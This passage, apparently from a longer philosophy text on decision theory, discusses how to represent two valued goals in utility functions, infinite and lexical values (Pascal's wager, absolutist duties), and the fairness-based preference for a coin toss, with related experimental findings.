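Now suppose that "only A" and "only B" both have the highest utility, and that the rescuer finds saving both at least as good as saving one. Then "both" has the highest utility too. With "neither" at 0 and the other three outcomes at 1, a = b = 1, and the formula becomes

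u(x, y) = x + y − xy.

This utility function is 0 if nobody survives and 1 otherwise. It describes a rescuer who needs only one witness, so either swimmer is enough and rescuing the second adds 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that wants both goals therefore assigns less than the maximum utility to achieving only one. If someone assigns the maximum to achieving only one, those numbers are not the agent's utilities for those outcomes.

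Keeney's general formula excludes this case because each attribute's weight must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a and b cannot equal 1. The exclusion follows from utility independence, which requires that the rescuer's preferences about B not depend on what happens to A. A rescuer with a = b = 1 violates this condition because she wants B to survive if A drowns but is indifferent to B's survival if A lives.

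Two honest tens could be scores on separate attributes in the same formula. Keeney gives each attribute its own utility function, scaled from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the attribute's weight. Saving A scores 1 on "A's survival", because nothing could be better for that attribute alone, and saving B scores 1 on "B's survival" for the same reason. The weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, but they could also be 0.3 and 0.6, in which case the rescuer isn't indifferent. Nora's ten for her sister may likewise mean that the evening would be perfect as far as seeing her sister goes.

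The tens could also be the top of a scale that covers only the available outcomes. If the rescuer can save just one swimmer, she may reasonably score "neither" at 0 and each single rescue at 10. When the second boat arrives, "both" must score above 10. Its score is 10/a, which is about 33 for a rescuer with a = 0.3, 20 for a = 0.5, and 12.5 for a = 0.8. If the scale stops at 10, the designer would have to lower the two old scores or falsely record the rescuer as indifferent between saving one and saving both.

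### Scoring a goal instead of an outcome

People usually score goals, and "A survives" is a goal that both "only A" and "both" achieve. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that assigns values to such partly described possibilities. The value of "A survives" is the average of the values of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A survives. For the rescuer, if p is the probability that B survives given that A does,

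V(A survives) = p × u(both) + (1 − p) × u(only A) = p + (1 − p)a.

With a = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, more than twice the value of saving only A. If the rescuer then learns that she has fuel for only one trip, p falls to 0 and the value falls to 0.3, although she cares about the swimmers as much as before.

We can therefore infer little about a from a score of 0.65 for "A survives". It could come from a = 0.3 and p = 0.5, from a = 0.5 and p = 0.3, or from a = 0.65 and no chance of saving B. *Separability* makes the general point that the utility of a proposition depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its basic desires. In its example, someone who can afford £600 a month might value a low rent yet assign a low utility to renting a flat for £300, likely because a flat that cheap is probably cramped or badly placed.

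Two goals can have equal scores even though the agent strictly prefers one of the outcomes that achieve them separately. Suppose that a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, that A has a 0.3 chance of surviving and B a 0.5 chance, and that the chances are independent. Then

V(A survives) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65,

V(B survives) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If this rescuer is told that she can save only one swimmer, she should save B. The friend would be wrong to infer from the equal scores that she might as well toss a coin.

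An agent can give both goals the maximum score and still want both. If the swimmers are clinging to the same float and the rescuer is certain that saving one means saving the other, then p = 1 and each goal has value 1, even with a = 0.3. The proof about maximal values still holds because it concerns the outcome "only A", which this rescuer values at 0.3. The friend can't conclude anything from Nora's tens until he asks whether she was imagining a week in which she might manage both the visit and the concert.

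### Wanting each goal, other things equal

Designers of planning programs often give a machine goals without any numbers. What the goals imply then depends on what it means to have one. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, first consider an absolute reading, on which an agent that wants A to survive finds every outcome in which A survives at least as good as every outcome in which A does not. This reading has a drastic consequence for an agent with two goals:

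1. A survives in "only A" and not in "only B", so only A ⪰ only B.
2. B survives in "only B" and not in "only A", so only B ⪰ only A.
3. So the agent is indifferent between them.

This indifference comes entirely from the definition of a goal, not from the agent's feelings about A and B. The definition looks worse with a third swimmer, C. Saving A and B must be at least as good as saving only C, because it saves A. But saving only C must also be at least as good as saving A and B, because it saves C, so the two outcomes are equally good. The same reasoning makes saving only A exactly as good as saving only C, so by transitivity saving A and B is no better than saving A alone. Doyle and colleagues prove that an agent with any number of independent goals of this kind can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure.

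Wellman and Doyle's definition, which compares outcomes with everything else held fixed, avoids this. "A survives" is a goal for the rescuer only if A ⪰ neither and both ⪰ only B, which means that a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 1. The matching conditions for B are b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 1. So having both goals means only that a and b are between 0 and 1. All four rescuers in the table have both goals, including the one who needs only a witness, and so does a rescuer who much prefers A to B.

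Some features fail the test because their value depends on circumstances. Wellman and Doyle give the example of wearing a raincoat, which is better than going without one when it rains and worse when it is dry, so neither option is a goal. The designer can fix the description by making the goal conditional on rain, or by replacing it with a more basic goal such as staying dry.

An agent can also want two things together and neither of them separately. Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking in which having both p and q is best, having neither comes next, and having just one is worst. A dinner host might feel this way about inviting a married couple, because inviting only one spouse would be worse than inviting neither. In the two-goal formula, a and b are then negative. A planning program that splits the host's goal of inviting both into two separate goals could end up inviting one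 spouse and counting that as progress.

The plan most likely to achieve a genuine goal is not always the best one. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, since it can have bad effects on other things the agent values. For example, the rescuer with a = 0.3 can try the risky manoeuvre, which saves both swimmers with probability 0.6, or go straight to A. Going straight to A raises A's chance of survival from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the rescuer's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.3.

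### Putting a weight on "A and B"

Scoring goals separately would work for the rescuer if she could also put a number on their combination. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) analyses languages that allow this. A user attaches weights to logical formulas, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the formulas it makes true. For example, a weight of 4 on "p and q" adds 4 to any outcome in which p and q both hold.

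The rescuer needs a weight of a on "A survives", b on "B survives" and 1 − a − b on "A and B survive". With a = b = 0.3 the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so saving both earns all three and has utility 1. With a = b = 0.8 they are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Here the first two weights both count a benefit that she gets only once, such as keeping the child from becoming an orphan, and the negative weight corrects for the double counting. It doesn't mean that she dislikes saving both. With a = b = 1 the weights are 1, 1 and −1, which give the same utilities as a single weight of 1 on "A or B survives".

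Uckelman and colleagues prove that weights on combinations of this kind, together with a constant, can express every utility function over a finite set of yes-or-no goals, and that each function has exactly one such set of weights. For two goals, their general rule gives the combination a weight of u(both) − u(only A) − u(only B) + u(neither), the same difference that detects complements and substitutes. They also prove that weights on single goals can express only additive functions, so a designer who allows only those weights has assumed that the rescuer's a and b sum to 1, regardless of her answers.

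The weight on "A and B" can stand for something the rescuer wants in its own right. *Separability* suggests that when an agent's preferences over a list of features are not separable, the list has probably left out one of the agent's basic desires. For example, someone who prefers steady pleasure to wild swings cares about steadiness as well as each day's pleasure. On this view, the rescuer with a = 0.3 has a third desire, that the couple stay together. That may describe her better, but who survives already determines whether the couple stay together, so the designer still has to enter this desire as a weight on the combination rather than as a third independent attribute.

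Putting all the weight on the combination is the opposite mistake. Under the resulting formula, u(x, y) = xy, saving one swimmer is worth no more than saving neither, so a rescue machine that could save only one would have no reason to try. Traditional planning programs work this way when given the goal "save A and B", because they count anything less than the whole goal as failure. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed three planning conferences from the 1990s and found that 55 of the 67 papers with actual planning algorithms defined success in this way. All-or-nothing scoring suits their example of a truck that must be both loaded and fuelled by seven in the morning, because a loaded truck without fuel is useless.

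Interactions take many more numbers to specify as the number of goals grows. If each of ten swimmers can live or die, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. A designer who allows every possible interaction also needs 1,024 numbers, a weight for each non-empty group of swimmers plus a constant. If the values simply add up, ten weights and a constant are enough. Uckelman and colleagues also study an intermediate class of functions that limits the size of the interacting groups. If only pairs can interact, the designer needs a constant, 10 single weights and 45 pair weights, or 56 numbers.

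## Two goals of infinite or absolute value

Nora's tens could also mean that she places infinite or absolute value on both goals, so that no amount of money or comfort could make up for missing her sister or the concert. Philosophers have mostly studied such values through an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal held that heaven is infinitely good, so any chance of reaching it outweighs everything a person could gain on earth. He concluded that a rational person should wager for God, which means living in a way that encourages belief.

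An old objection is that other gods might exist. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, calls two of them Argle and Bargle. Suppose that each gives heaven to its own followers and that nobody can follow both. Iris is 99 per cent sure that Argle exists and gives Bargle the remaining 1 per cent. Her utilities are:

| | Argle exists (0.99) | Bargle exists (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Argle | ∞ | 5 |
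| Follow Bargle | 5 | ∞ |
| Follow neither | 10 | 10 |

Adding a finite number to ∞ gives ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive probability. So

EU(follow Argle) = 0.99 × ∞ + 0.01 × 5 = ∞,

EU(follow Bargle) = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞.

If heaven has infinite value, a 99 per cent chance of it has the same expected value as a 1 per cent chance. Tossing a coin to choose between the two gods has the same expected value as following either one. So does tossing a coin to choose between following Argle and following neither, because 1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × 10 = ∞, where 10 is the value of following neither.

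*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) develops this problem from earlier work by the philosopher Antony Duff. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still end up a believer. If Iris gives that any positive probability, having a beer has infinite expected utility too, and all her options tie. Hájek points out that if her coin lands against Argle, repeating Pascal's reasoning gives her no reason to follow Argle anyway, because her expected utility is still infinite whatever she does next.

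Iris would surely prefer a 99 per cent chance of heaven to a 1 per cent chance, so these infinite numbers are not her utilities. They would also be wrong for Nora, because an evening with both goals would be worth ∞ + ∞ = ∞, no more than an evening with one.

### Why ordinary utilities exclude priceless goals

A person who considers heaven infinitely good violates the continuity axiom. For example, Iris ranks heaven above a life worth 10, and that life above one worth 5. Continuity requires some lottery between heaven and the life worth 5 to be as good as the life worth 10. But any positive chance of heaven makes the lottery better than the life worth 10, and a zero chance makes it worse, so no probability works.

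Bartha notes that using ∞ as a utility also violates independence. A half chance of heaven with a life worth 10 otherwise should be better than a half chance of heaven with a life worth 5 otherwise, yet both have the value ∞. This problem comes from the arithmetic of ∞, and a better number system can fix it. But no real-valued utility function can represent the failure of continuity, because that failure is part of the preference itself. If heaven had utility 1,000,005, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of heaven with a life worth 5 otherwise would be worth about 6, and Iris would have to prefer a life worth 10 for certain. A larger finite utility for heaven would only lower the probability at which this happens.

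A large finite value may still be enough. Hájek describes a version of the wager in which heaven is worth just enough to persuade the most sceptical person who gives God a real chance of existing. With finite values, a 99 per cent chance of achieving a goal ranks above a 1 per cent chance, and two goals can be worth more than one. But finite values also imply that a small enough risk to either goal is acceptable for the sake of convenience. Nora may accept that, which would mean that "priceless" overstated how much she values the goals.

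If she doesn't agree, she could use infinite numbers that work more like finite ones. The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include an infinite number ω for which 0.99ω is greater than 0.01ω, and 2ω is greater than ω. Hájek objects that ω + 1 is also greater than ω, so heaven would no longer be the best possible thing, as Pascal believed. This objection doesn't apply to Nora, because she thinks achieving both goals is better than achieving one and so needs values that can increase.

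### Comparing the chances

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a simpler solution. When several options have infinite expected utility, the agent should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Under this rule, Iris should follow Argle. If she thought the two gods equally likely, and life following each one otherwise equally good, she would face a real tie and could pick either one arbitrarily.

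Bartha replies that this rule looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a wider theory of preference. One such theory uses stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends as a general guide to choice under uncertainty. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Iris has a 0.99 chance of heaven if she follows Argle and a 0.01 chance if she follows Bargle, with a life worth 5 otherwise in both cases. Following Argle therefore dominates following Bargle, and the comparison doesn't require multiplying by ∞.

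However, following Argle does not dominate following neither god, because following neither guarantees a life worth at least 10. Dominance alone therefore permits Iris to ignore both gods. Schlesinger's rule has a different limitation, since it gives no answer if Bargle's heaven is better than Argle's.

### Relative utilities

Bartha measures the value of an outcome by comparing it with another outcome and a baseline. The relative utility U(A, B; Z) corresponds to the ratio of A's distance above the baseline Z to B's distance above it. It is infinite if the agent would give up B for a lottery that yields A with any nonzero chance, however small, and Z otherwise. This definition uses only preferences between lotteries, so it doesn't require an infinite quantity of anything.

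To choose, the agent calculates each option's expected utility relative to the best outcome. Heaven has a relative utility of 1 and every earthly life has 0.

| Option | Ordinary expected utility | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Argle | ∞ | 0.99 |
| Toss a coin between the gods | ∞ | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin between Argle and neither | ∞ | 0.495 |
| Follow Bargle | ∞ | 0.01 |
| Follow neither | 10 | 0 |

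Bartha proves that these relative utilities exist for any agent whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than continuity. But equal relative utilities do not imply indifference. Lives worth 5 and 10 both score 0 relative to heaven, although Iris prefers the life worth 10. When options tie, she has to discard any that are dominated, choose a new baseline and calculate again.

The method also needs more information when the prizes differ. Suppose that Argle offers an endless life of finite happiness and Bargle an endless life of infinite happiness. Iris prefers Bargle's heaven, but she must also consider whether she would give up a guaranteed place in Argle's heaven for a chance of Bargle's, with an ordinary mortal life if she loses. If she would accept any chance, however small, Bargle's heaven is infinitely better relative to Argle's, and she should follow Bargle despite the 1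 per cent chance. If she would refuse any chance short of certainty, the two heavens have a relative utility of 1, and she should follow Argle. Bartha finds the refusal more reasonable but treats the choice as a matter of taste.

### Putting goals in order of priority

Another repair replaces the single utility number with a list. In 1954 Melvin Hausner and Robert Thrall showed how to represent preferences with lists that an agent compares one entry at a time, the way a dictionary orders words. In Hájek's version, each option has an expected heavenly value and an expected earthly value. The agent compares the heavenly values first, and the earthly values only if the heavenly ones are equal.

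Nora could put both of her priceless goals in the first entry and everything else in the second. The first entry can use ordinary numbers, such as 1 for her sister alone, 1 for the concert alone and 2 for both, or other numbers if the goals interact. She would then be indifferent between the two goals if all else were equal, would want both, and would not give up either for any amount of money. But if the two evenings tied in the first entry, she would choose the one with the cheaper taxi.

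She could instead put one goal strictly above the other, but then the lower goal would matter only in exact ties. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses a donor who does this with art and poverty relief. The example responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose the donor can make one of three grants:

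| Grant | Chance of a new masterpiece | Poor people helped |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2000 | 0 |
| Y | 0.1999 | 1,000,000 |
| Z | 0.2000 | 1 |

The donor ranks Z first, X second and Y last. X and Z have exactly equal chances of producing a masterpiece, so helping one person breaks the tie in Z's favor. Y ranks last because helping a million people cannot make up for a chance that is lower by 0.0001. Exact ties are rare, so poverty would hardly ever affect the donor's decisions. Huemer adds that almost anyone, if trained and paid to make art, has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor would spend the whole budget on art.

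Treating small differences in chance as ties would give the poverty goal more influence, but it can produce cycles of preference. Suppose the donor ignores differences of up to 0.001 and is comparing three grants. Their chances of producing a masterpiece are 0.2000, 0.1995 and 0.1989, and they help 0, 100 and 200 people respectively. The second grant beats the first, and the third beats the second, because each helps more people. But the first beats the third, because their chances differ by 0.0011, which is too much to ignore.

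### Two duties that allow no exceptions

Moral absolutists believe that some acts are always wrong, whatever good they would do. Kant, for example, held that people must always keep their promises. Suppose Nora has promised to spend the evening with her sister and has also promised the pianist that she will come to the concert that night. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, uses a model that assigns +∞ to fulfilling an absolute duty and −∞ to violating one. Whichever promise Nora keeps, she breaks the other, so the value of each option is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The model therefore neither ranks the options nor makes them equal. Risk extends the problem to more choices, because an option with some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one has no defined expected value.

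A priority list could help here too. If the first entry counts broken promises, each evening breaks one, so they tie and Nora can decide by asking who would be more disappointed. Absolutists may object to counting, because they typically deny that anyone may violate a duty once to avoid violating it five times later. They could accept counting only for cases where every option breaks a promise.

### Absolute duties under uncertainty

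In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that absolutists have trouble even with a single duty when they don't know whether an act would violate it. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The absolutist believes she may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent person, and she doesn't know whether the skier is aware of the danger.

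If any chance that the target is innocent rules out shooting, similar reasoning will rule out almost everything, since almost any act might violate some duty. But the duty will almost never apply if it forbids shooting only when the target is certainly innocent. The natural compromise is to forbid shooting once the chance of innocence reaches some threshold, such as 10 per cent.

Tarsney defends a probability threshold using stochastic dominance. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a football game. If you did promise, helping is worth +∞ and going to the game −∞. If you didn't, helping is worth 5 and the game 20. Helping stochastically dominates going to the game exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 0.5. This argument gives a principled basis for the threshold, but Tarsney acknowledges that the threshold is too lenient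 for serious duties. For example, a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, but the threshold does not forbid it.

Jackson and Smith's main objection to thresholds involves a second skier, who threatens ten other people. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier independently has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. The absolutist may shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, which exceeds the threshold. She therefore may not shoot both, even though each shot is permissible whether or not she fires the other. Huemer extends the argument to courts. If each of 10,000 convictions independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of being mistaken, the chance that at least one innocent person is punished is about 63 per cent.

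Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so the absolutist may shoot both. This resolves the skier case, but Huemer argues that a threshold for each individual permits much worse acts. For example, a soldier could end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the threshold permits destroying a city but forbids the single shot. The absolutist could also limit the expected number of innocent deaths, but that requires adding up risks to different people, which the reply was meant to avoid.

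Tarsney suggests applying the threshold to each choice separately. The absolutist may then shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, as long as she could also have shot either one alone. If her only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, she faces a single choice with a 15.36 per cent risk, so she must let twenty people die. Tarsney accepts that this is counterintuitive but considers it the least bad position for an absolutist.

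Huemer recommends giving the duty a large finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability of violating the duty. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 100 people die. Shooting one skier then has an expected harm equal to 0.08 × 100 = 8 deaths and saves 10 people. Shooting both has an expected harm equal to 16 deaths and saves 20 people, whether it takes one bullet or two. The absolutist may therefore shoot both. But she would also have to accept killing someone she knew to be innocent if that would save more than 100 people.

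## A mother with one treat and two children: strictly preferring a coin toss

Huemer multiplies the weight of a duty by the probability of violating it, so a duty counts half as much when that probability is halved. Expected utility theory applies the same rule to all values. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged this rule with a case about fairness, in which an official must give something indivisible to one of two equally deserving people. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, retold the case with a mother who has one treat and two children.

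A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than simply hand it to either child, because the toss gives both of them a chance. Her indifference between the children is genuine, since if Ben's treat were slightly bigger than Abbie's, she would rather give Ben his than give Abbie hers. She thinks the coin makes her decision better, whereas for the donkey it would only break the tie.

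### Why expected utility gives the toss no advantage

Suppose the mother's utility is 1 if either child gets the treat and 0 if nobody does. Then

EU(toss) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1,

which is exactly the utility of giving the treat to Abbie or to Ben. Her strict preference for the toss therefore violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one.

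The conflict doesn't depend on an exact tie. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the mother slightly prefers giving the treat to Ben, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either child. The expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of the two gifts, so it can't be higher than the utility of giving the treat to Ben.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss another argument against the mother's preference, one that uses no probabilities. If the coin lands heads, Abbie gets the treat, and if it lands tails, Ben does. The mother finds these outcomes equally good, so giving the treat to Abbie, giving it to Ben and tossing the coin have equally good results however the coin lands. A principle called state dominance therefore requires her to be indifferent among the three options. Bradley and Stefánsson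 reply that this comparison leaves out the children's chances. A direct gift gives one child a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0, while the toss gives each a chance of 1/2, and someone can care about that difference even if she is indifferent about who gets the treat.

### Rules that favour the toss

One rule that favours the toss multiplies the two children's chances. Another adds their square roots.

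| Option | Abbie's chance | Ben's chance | Expected utility | Product of chances | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The square-root rule fits Bradley and Stefánsson's proposed explanation that chances, like money, have diminishing marginal value. Under the rule, a 50% chance is worth about 0.71 and a certainty is worth 1, so two 50% chances are together worth more than one certainty.

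The product rule goes too far. It ranks giving the treat to Abbie no higher than throwing it away. If the dog had a 99 per cent chance of eating the treat during the toss, the rule would still rank the toss above giving the treat to Abbie, because each child would have some chance of getting it.

Multiplying the children's overall welfare gives more sensible results. Suppose each child has a welfare of 10 without the treat and 11 with it. Giving the treat directly to one child scores 11 × 10 = 110, the toss scores 10.5 × 10.5 = 110.25, and throwing the treat away scores 100. The mother still prefers the toss, but only if the dog's chance of getting the treat is below about 2.4 per cent.

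The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has developed a related approach that he calls geometric rationality. It combines people's interests with a geometric average, which for two people with equal weight is the square root of the product. With the chances in the table, the toss scores √0.25 = 0.5 and each direct gift scores 0, the same ranking as under the product rule. The mother must work out each child's expected benefit before taking the geometric average across the children. If she took the geometric average after the coin landed, she would get √(1 × 0) = 0 for either heads or tails, and the toss would lose its advantage.

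### Describing the outcomes more finely

The mother can also keep expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose it has utility 1 if a child gets the treat by her decision, and utility 1.1 if a child gets it by a fair draw. The toss then has expected utility 1.1, so she should prefer it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* favours this solution, as it did for Emily's mugs, because an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, and a rational agent can care about fairness.

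One objection is that this method can excuse any preference, because whenever someone's choices seem to violate independence, we can add a feature to the outcomes that makes the choices fit. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that argues for dropping the axiom, therefore distinguishes two versions of it. The first includes in the outcomes whatever context influenced the choice, so no behaviour could violate it. The second counts only tangible things, such as money or treats, as outcomes, and people often violate it.

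*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that the theory rules out no behaviour by itself, but points out that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only when combined with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win, and then check whether their moves make sense. We can also check the mother's explanation. If she values a fair draw, she should refuse a coin that always lands heads, and she should be just as happy to draw straws. If she insisted on the coin and refused the straws, fairness would not explain her preference.

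A more technical problem is that the finer description interferes with the usual method of measuring utility, in which the agent compares lotteries over outcomes. A lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without a draw" and "Ben gets the treat without a draw" is impossible, because the lottery would itself be a draw. The mother can hardly be expected to rank it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that Jeffrey's theory may avoid the problem, because it assigns values to propositions instead of lotteries, and "Abbie or Ben gets the treat without a draw" is a consistent proposition.

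### Fairness before and after the draw

Others keep the simple outcomes and accept that the mother violates independence. Bradley and Stefánsson consider her preference permissible but not required. They leave open whether to describe the outcomes in more detail or give up state dominance.

Economists distinguish ex ante fairness, which concerns people's prospects before a draw, from ex post fairness, which concerns what they have afterwards. The mother must care about ex ante fairness, because ex post fairness gives her no reason to toss a coin. Whether she tosses it or not, one child ends up with the treat and the other with nothing.

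*Fairness, risk preferences and independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) compares two coin tosses between two people. In the first, both people get 1 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In the second, the coin determines which person gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in either toss, so the tosses are equally fair ex ante, but only the first is fair ex post. An expected utility maximiser can prefer the first toss by giving unequal outcomes a lower utility. The rescuer with a = 0.3 had a similar preference when she chose the all-or-nothing plan.

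Ex ante fairness does conflict with independence, as another of their examples shows. Suppose you find $8 for yourself and $5 for another person at least as good as $7 each. Now suppose you choose one of these divisions, but a coin toss decides between it and a third outcome, in which you get $1,000 and the other person gets nothing. You might now prefer $7 each, to make up for the risk that the other person gets nothing. Independence forbids this change, because the third outcome is equally likely whichever division you choose.

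Fudenberg and Levine point out that five leading economic models of fairness ignore ex ante fairness when economists extend them to lotteries using expected utility. Some of these models can instead use each person's expected income in place of their actual income. This allows for ex ante fairness, but it can't distinguish the two coin tosses above, since everyone's expected income is 0.5 in both. An agent can care about both kinds of fairness, but its preferences among gambles with its own money will then depend on what the other person gets.

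### Rejecting the preference

Diamond aimed his example at the economist John Harsanyi, whose version of utilitarianism makes the three options equally good. A utilitarian can answer that the toss produces no extra welfare, because there is still one treat and one child who enjoys it. Tossing a coin might prevent a quarrel or a suspicion of favouritism, but then the outcomes differ, so the mother's preference doesn't violate independence. The utilitarian has to say that she would have no reason to toss if neither child would ever learn how she decided. Anyone who thinks she would still owe Ben a chance will reject this.

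*On The Independence Axiom* discusses a milder reply by a writer known as Academian, about a parent who must give a car to one of two children. On this view, calling the parent indifferent means only that the parent has no preference among the options strong enough to justify giving up any probability of something important. The parent may still prefer the toss in a weaker sense, with fairness mattering only when everything else is tied.

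Academian's account describes some parents well, such as a mother who would toss the coin only if there were no risk of losing the treat to the dog. It does not fit a mother who would accept a 1 per cent risk, because she gives up some probability of a child enjoying the treat for the sake of a fair draw.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abbie should get the treat. The mother still has one treat and two children. If tossing was better than giving the treat to Abbie before, it still seems better, so she should toss again. By the same reasoning she would keep tossing forever, and neither child would get the treat. If she were willing to pay a penny for each toss, she would also run out of money.

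In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used this kind of problem to argue for independence. He showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out the plan it made at the start (dynamic consistency) and bases each choice only on what can still happen (the meaning of "consequentialism" in this context).

Machina rejects the second condition for agents like the mother. A risk that someone has already borne can still matter. Ben had a chance of getting the treat, and the mother can tell him so when he asks for another toss.

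The product rule shows why tossing again would be unfair. Suppose the mother plans to give Ben the treat if the coin lands tails, and is deciding what to do if it lands heads.

| Plan for heads | Abbie's overall chance | Ben's overall chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.1875 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tossing again only after heads would give Ben two chances to win and Abbie only one. If the mother instead planned to toss again however the first coin landed, each child's chance would still be 1/2, and the first toss would be pointless. As long as she evaluates the whole plan, she has no reason to toss twice.

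The philosopher Edward McClennen called an agent that sticks to its original plan in this way a resolute chooser. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what it will prefer later and plans around that. The difference matters if the mother slightly prefers Ben. Suppose she can toss only once, and afterwards considers only what can still happen. If Abbie wins the toss, the mother will give the treat to Ben anyway. If she foresees this, she knows the toss gives Abbie no real chance. To hold a fair draw, she must be resolute or ask someone else to hand over the treat.

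Garrabrant similarly objects, in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, that the arguments for utility theory assume an agent who observes one result stops caring about what would have happened otherwise. The mother does not fit this assumption, because she still counts the chance that Ben would have won. This seems reasonable for her, since Ben's chance is part of how she treated him. It is less obvious that someone gambling alone should care about a prize that can no longer be won.

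Describing the outcomes in more detail also stops the repeated tossing. Once the coin has landed heads, "Abbie gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is better than "Ben gets the treat after losing a fair toss". The mother can then consider only future outcomes and still give the treat to Abbie, because the descriptions of those outcomes include the result of the toss.

### Why people randomise in experiments

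People use lotteries to allocate things they can't divide. Fudenberg and Levine mention the military draft as evidence that people care about ex ante fairness. *Probabilistic social preference* (2018) tested a laboratory version of the mother's choice, in which participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. For each pair of allocations, such as $20 for the participant or $20 for the partner, participants chose the probability of each in steps of 0.1.

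A substantial share of participants randomised, but 86 participants, or 54.8 per cent, chose the allocation that paid them more whenever there was one. Unlike the mother, the participants had their own money at stake. Someone who gives a partner a 30 per cent chance of the $20 gives up $6 of expected income, so the choice may show generosity more than a concern for impartial treatment.

Participants could also set their partner's chance of getting $20 when they would get nothing either way. In one of the two experiments, 48.9 per cent gave the partner an even chance or less. This result is hard to interpret. These participants may have disliked the partner having better prospects than they did, but a purely selfish participant would have been indifferent and could have chosen any probability.

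Other experiments use private bets, which don't involve fairness, to separate the reasons for randomising. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, asked 218 students at the University of Toronto to bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. The students could choose a shape or set the odds for a random draw between the two bets. They also compared each bet with lotteries with known chances of winning the same prize. They could name one chance at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range of chances over which a 50-50 draw would decide between the two.

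These answers help show why a student randomised. An indifferent student values each bet at exactly 50 per cent. A student who dislikes unknown odds may randomise as a hedge, because an even draw between the two bets guarantees a 50 per cent chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. Bradley and Stefánsson explain both this hedging and the mother's toss by the diminishing value of chances.

A third group of students gave answers that even hedging can't explain. Suppose a student gives a range from 45 to 55 per cent for both bets, has complete preferences, and never finds a mixture worse than both of its parts.

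1. At 54 per cent, she lets an even draw decide between the left bet and the lottery. She must therefore find this draw at least as good as the lottery.
2. The same is true of an even draw between the right bet and the lottery.
3. An even mixture of these two draws must then also be at least as good as the 54 per cent lottery.
4. But half of that mixture is an even draw between the two bets, which wins 50 per cent of the time. The other half wins 54 per cent of the time, so the whole mixture wins 52 per cent of the time.
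5. She would therefore have to find a 52 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 54 per cent chance, which is absurd.

The argument fails at the first step if she has a preferential gap, because she may use the draw without finding it at least as good as the lottery. Halevy and colleagues therefore treat such answers as signs of incomplete preferences.

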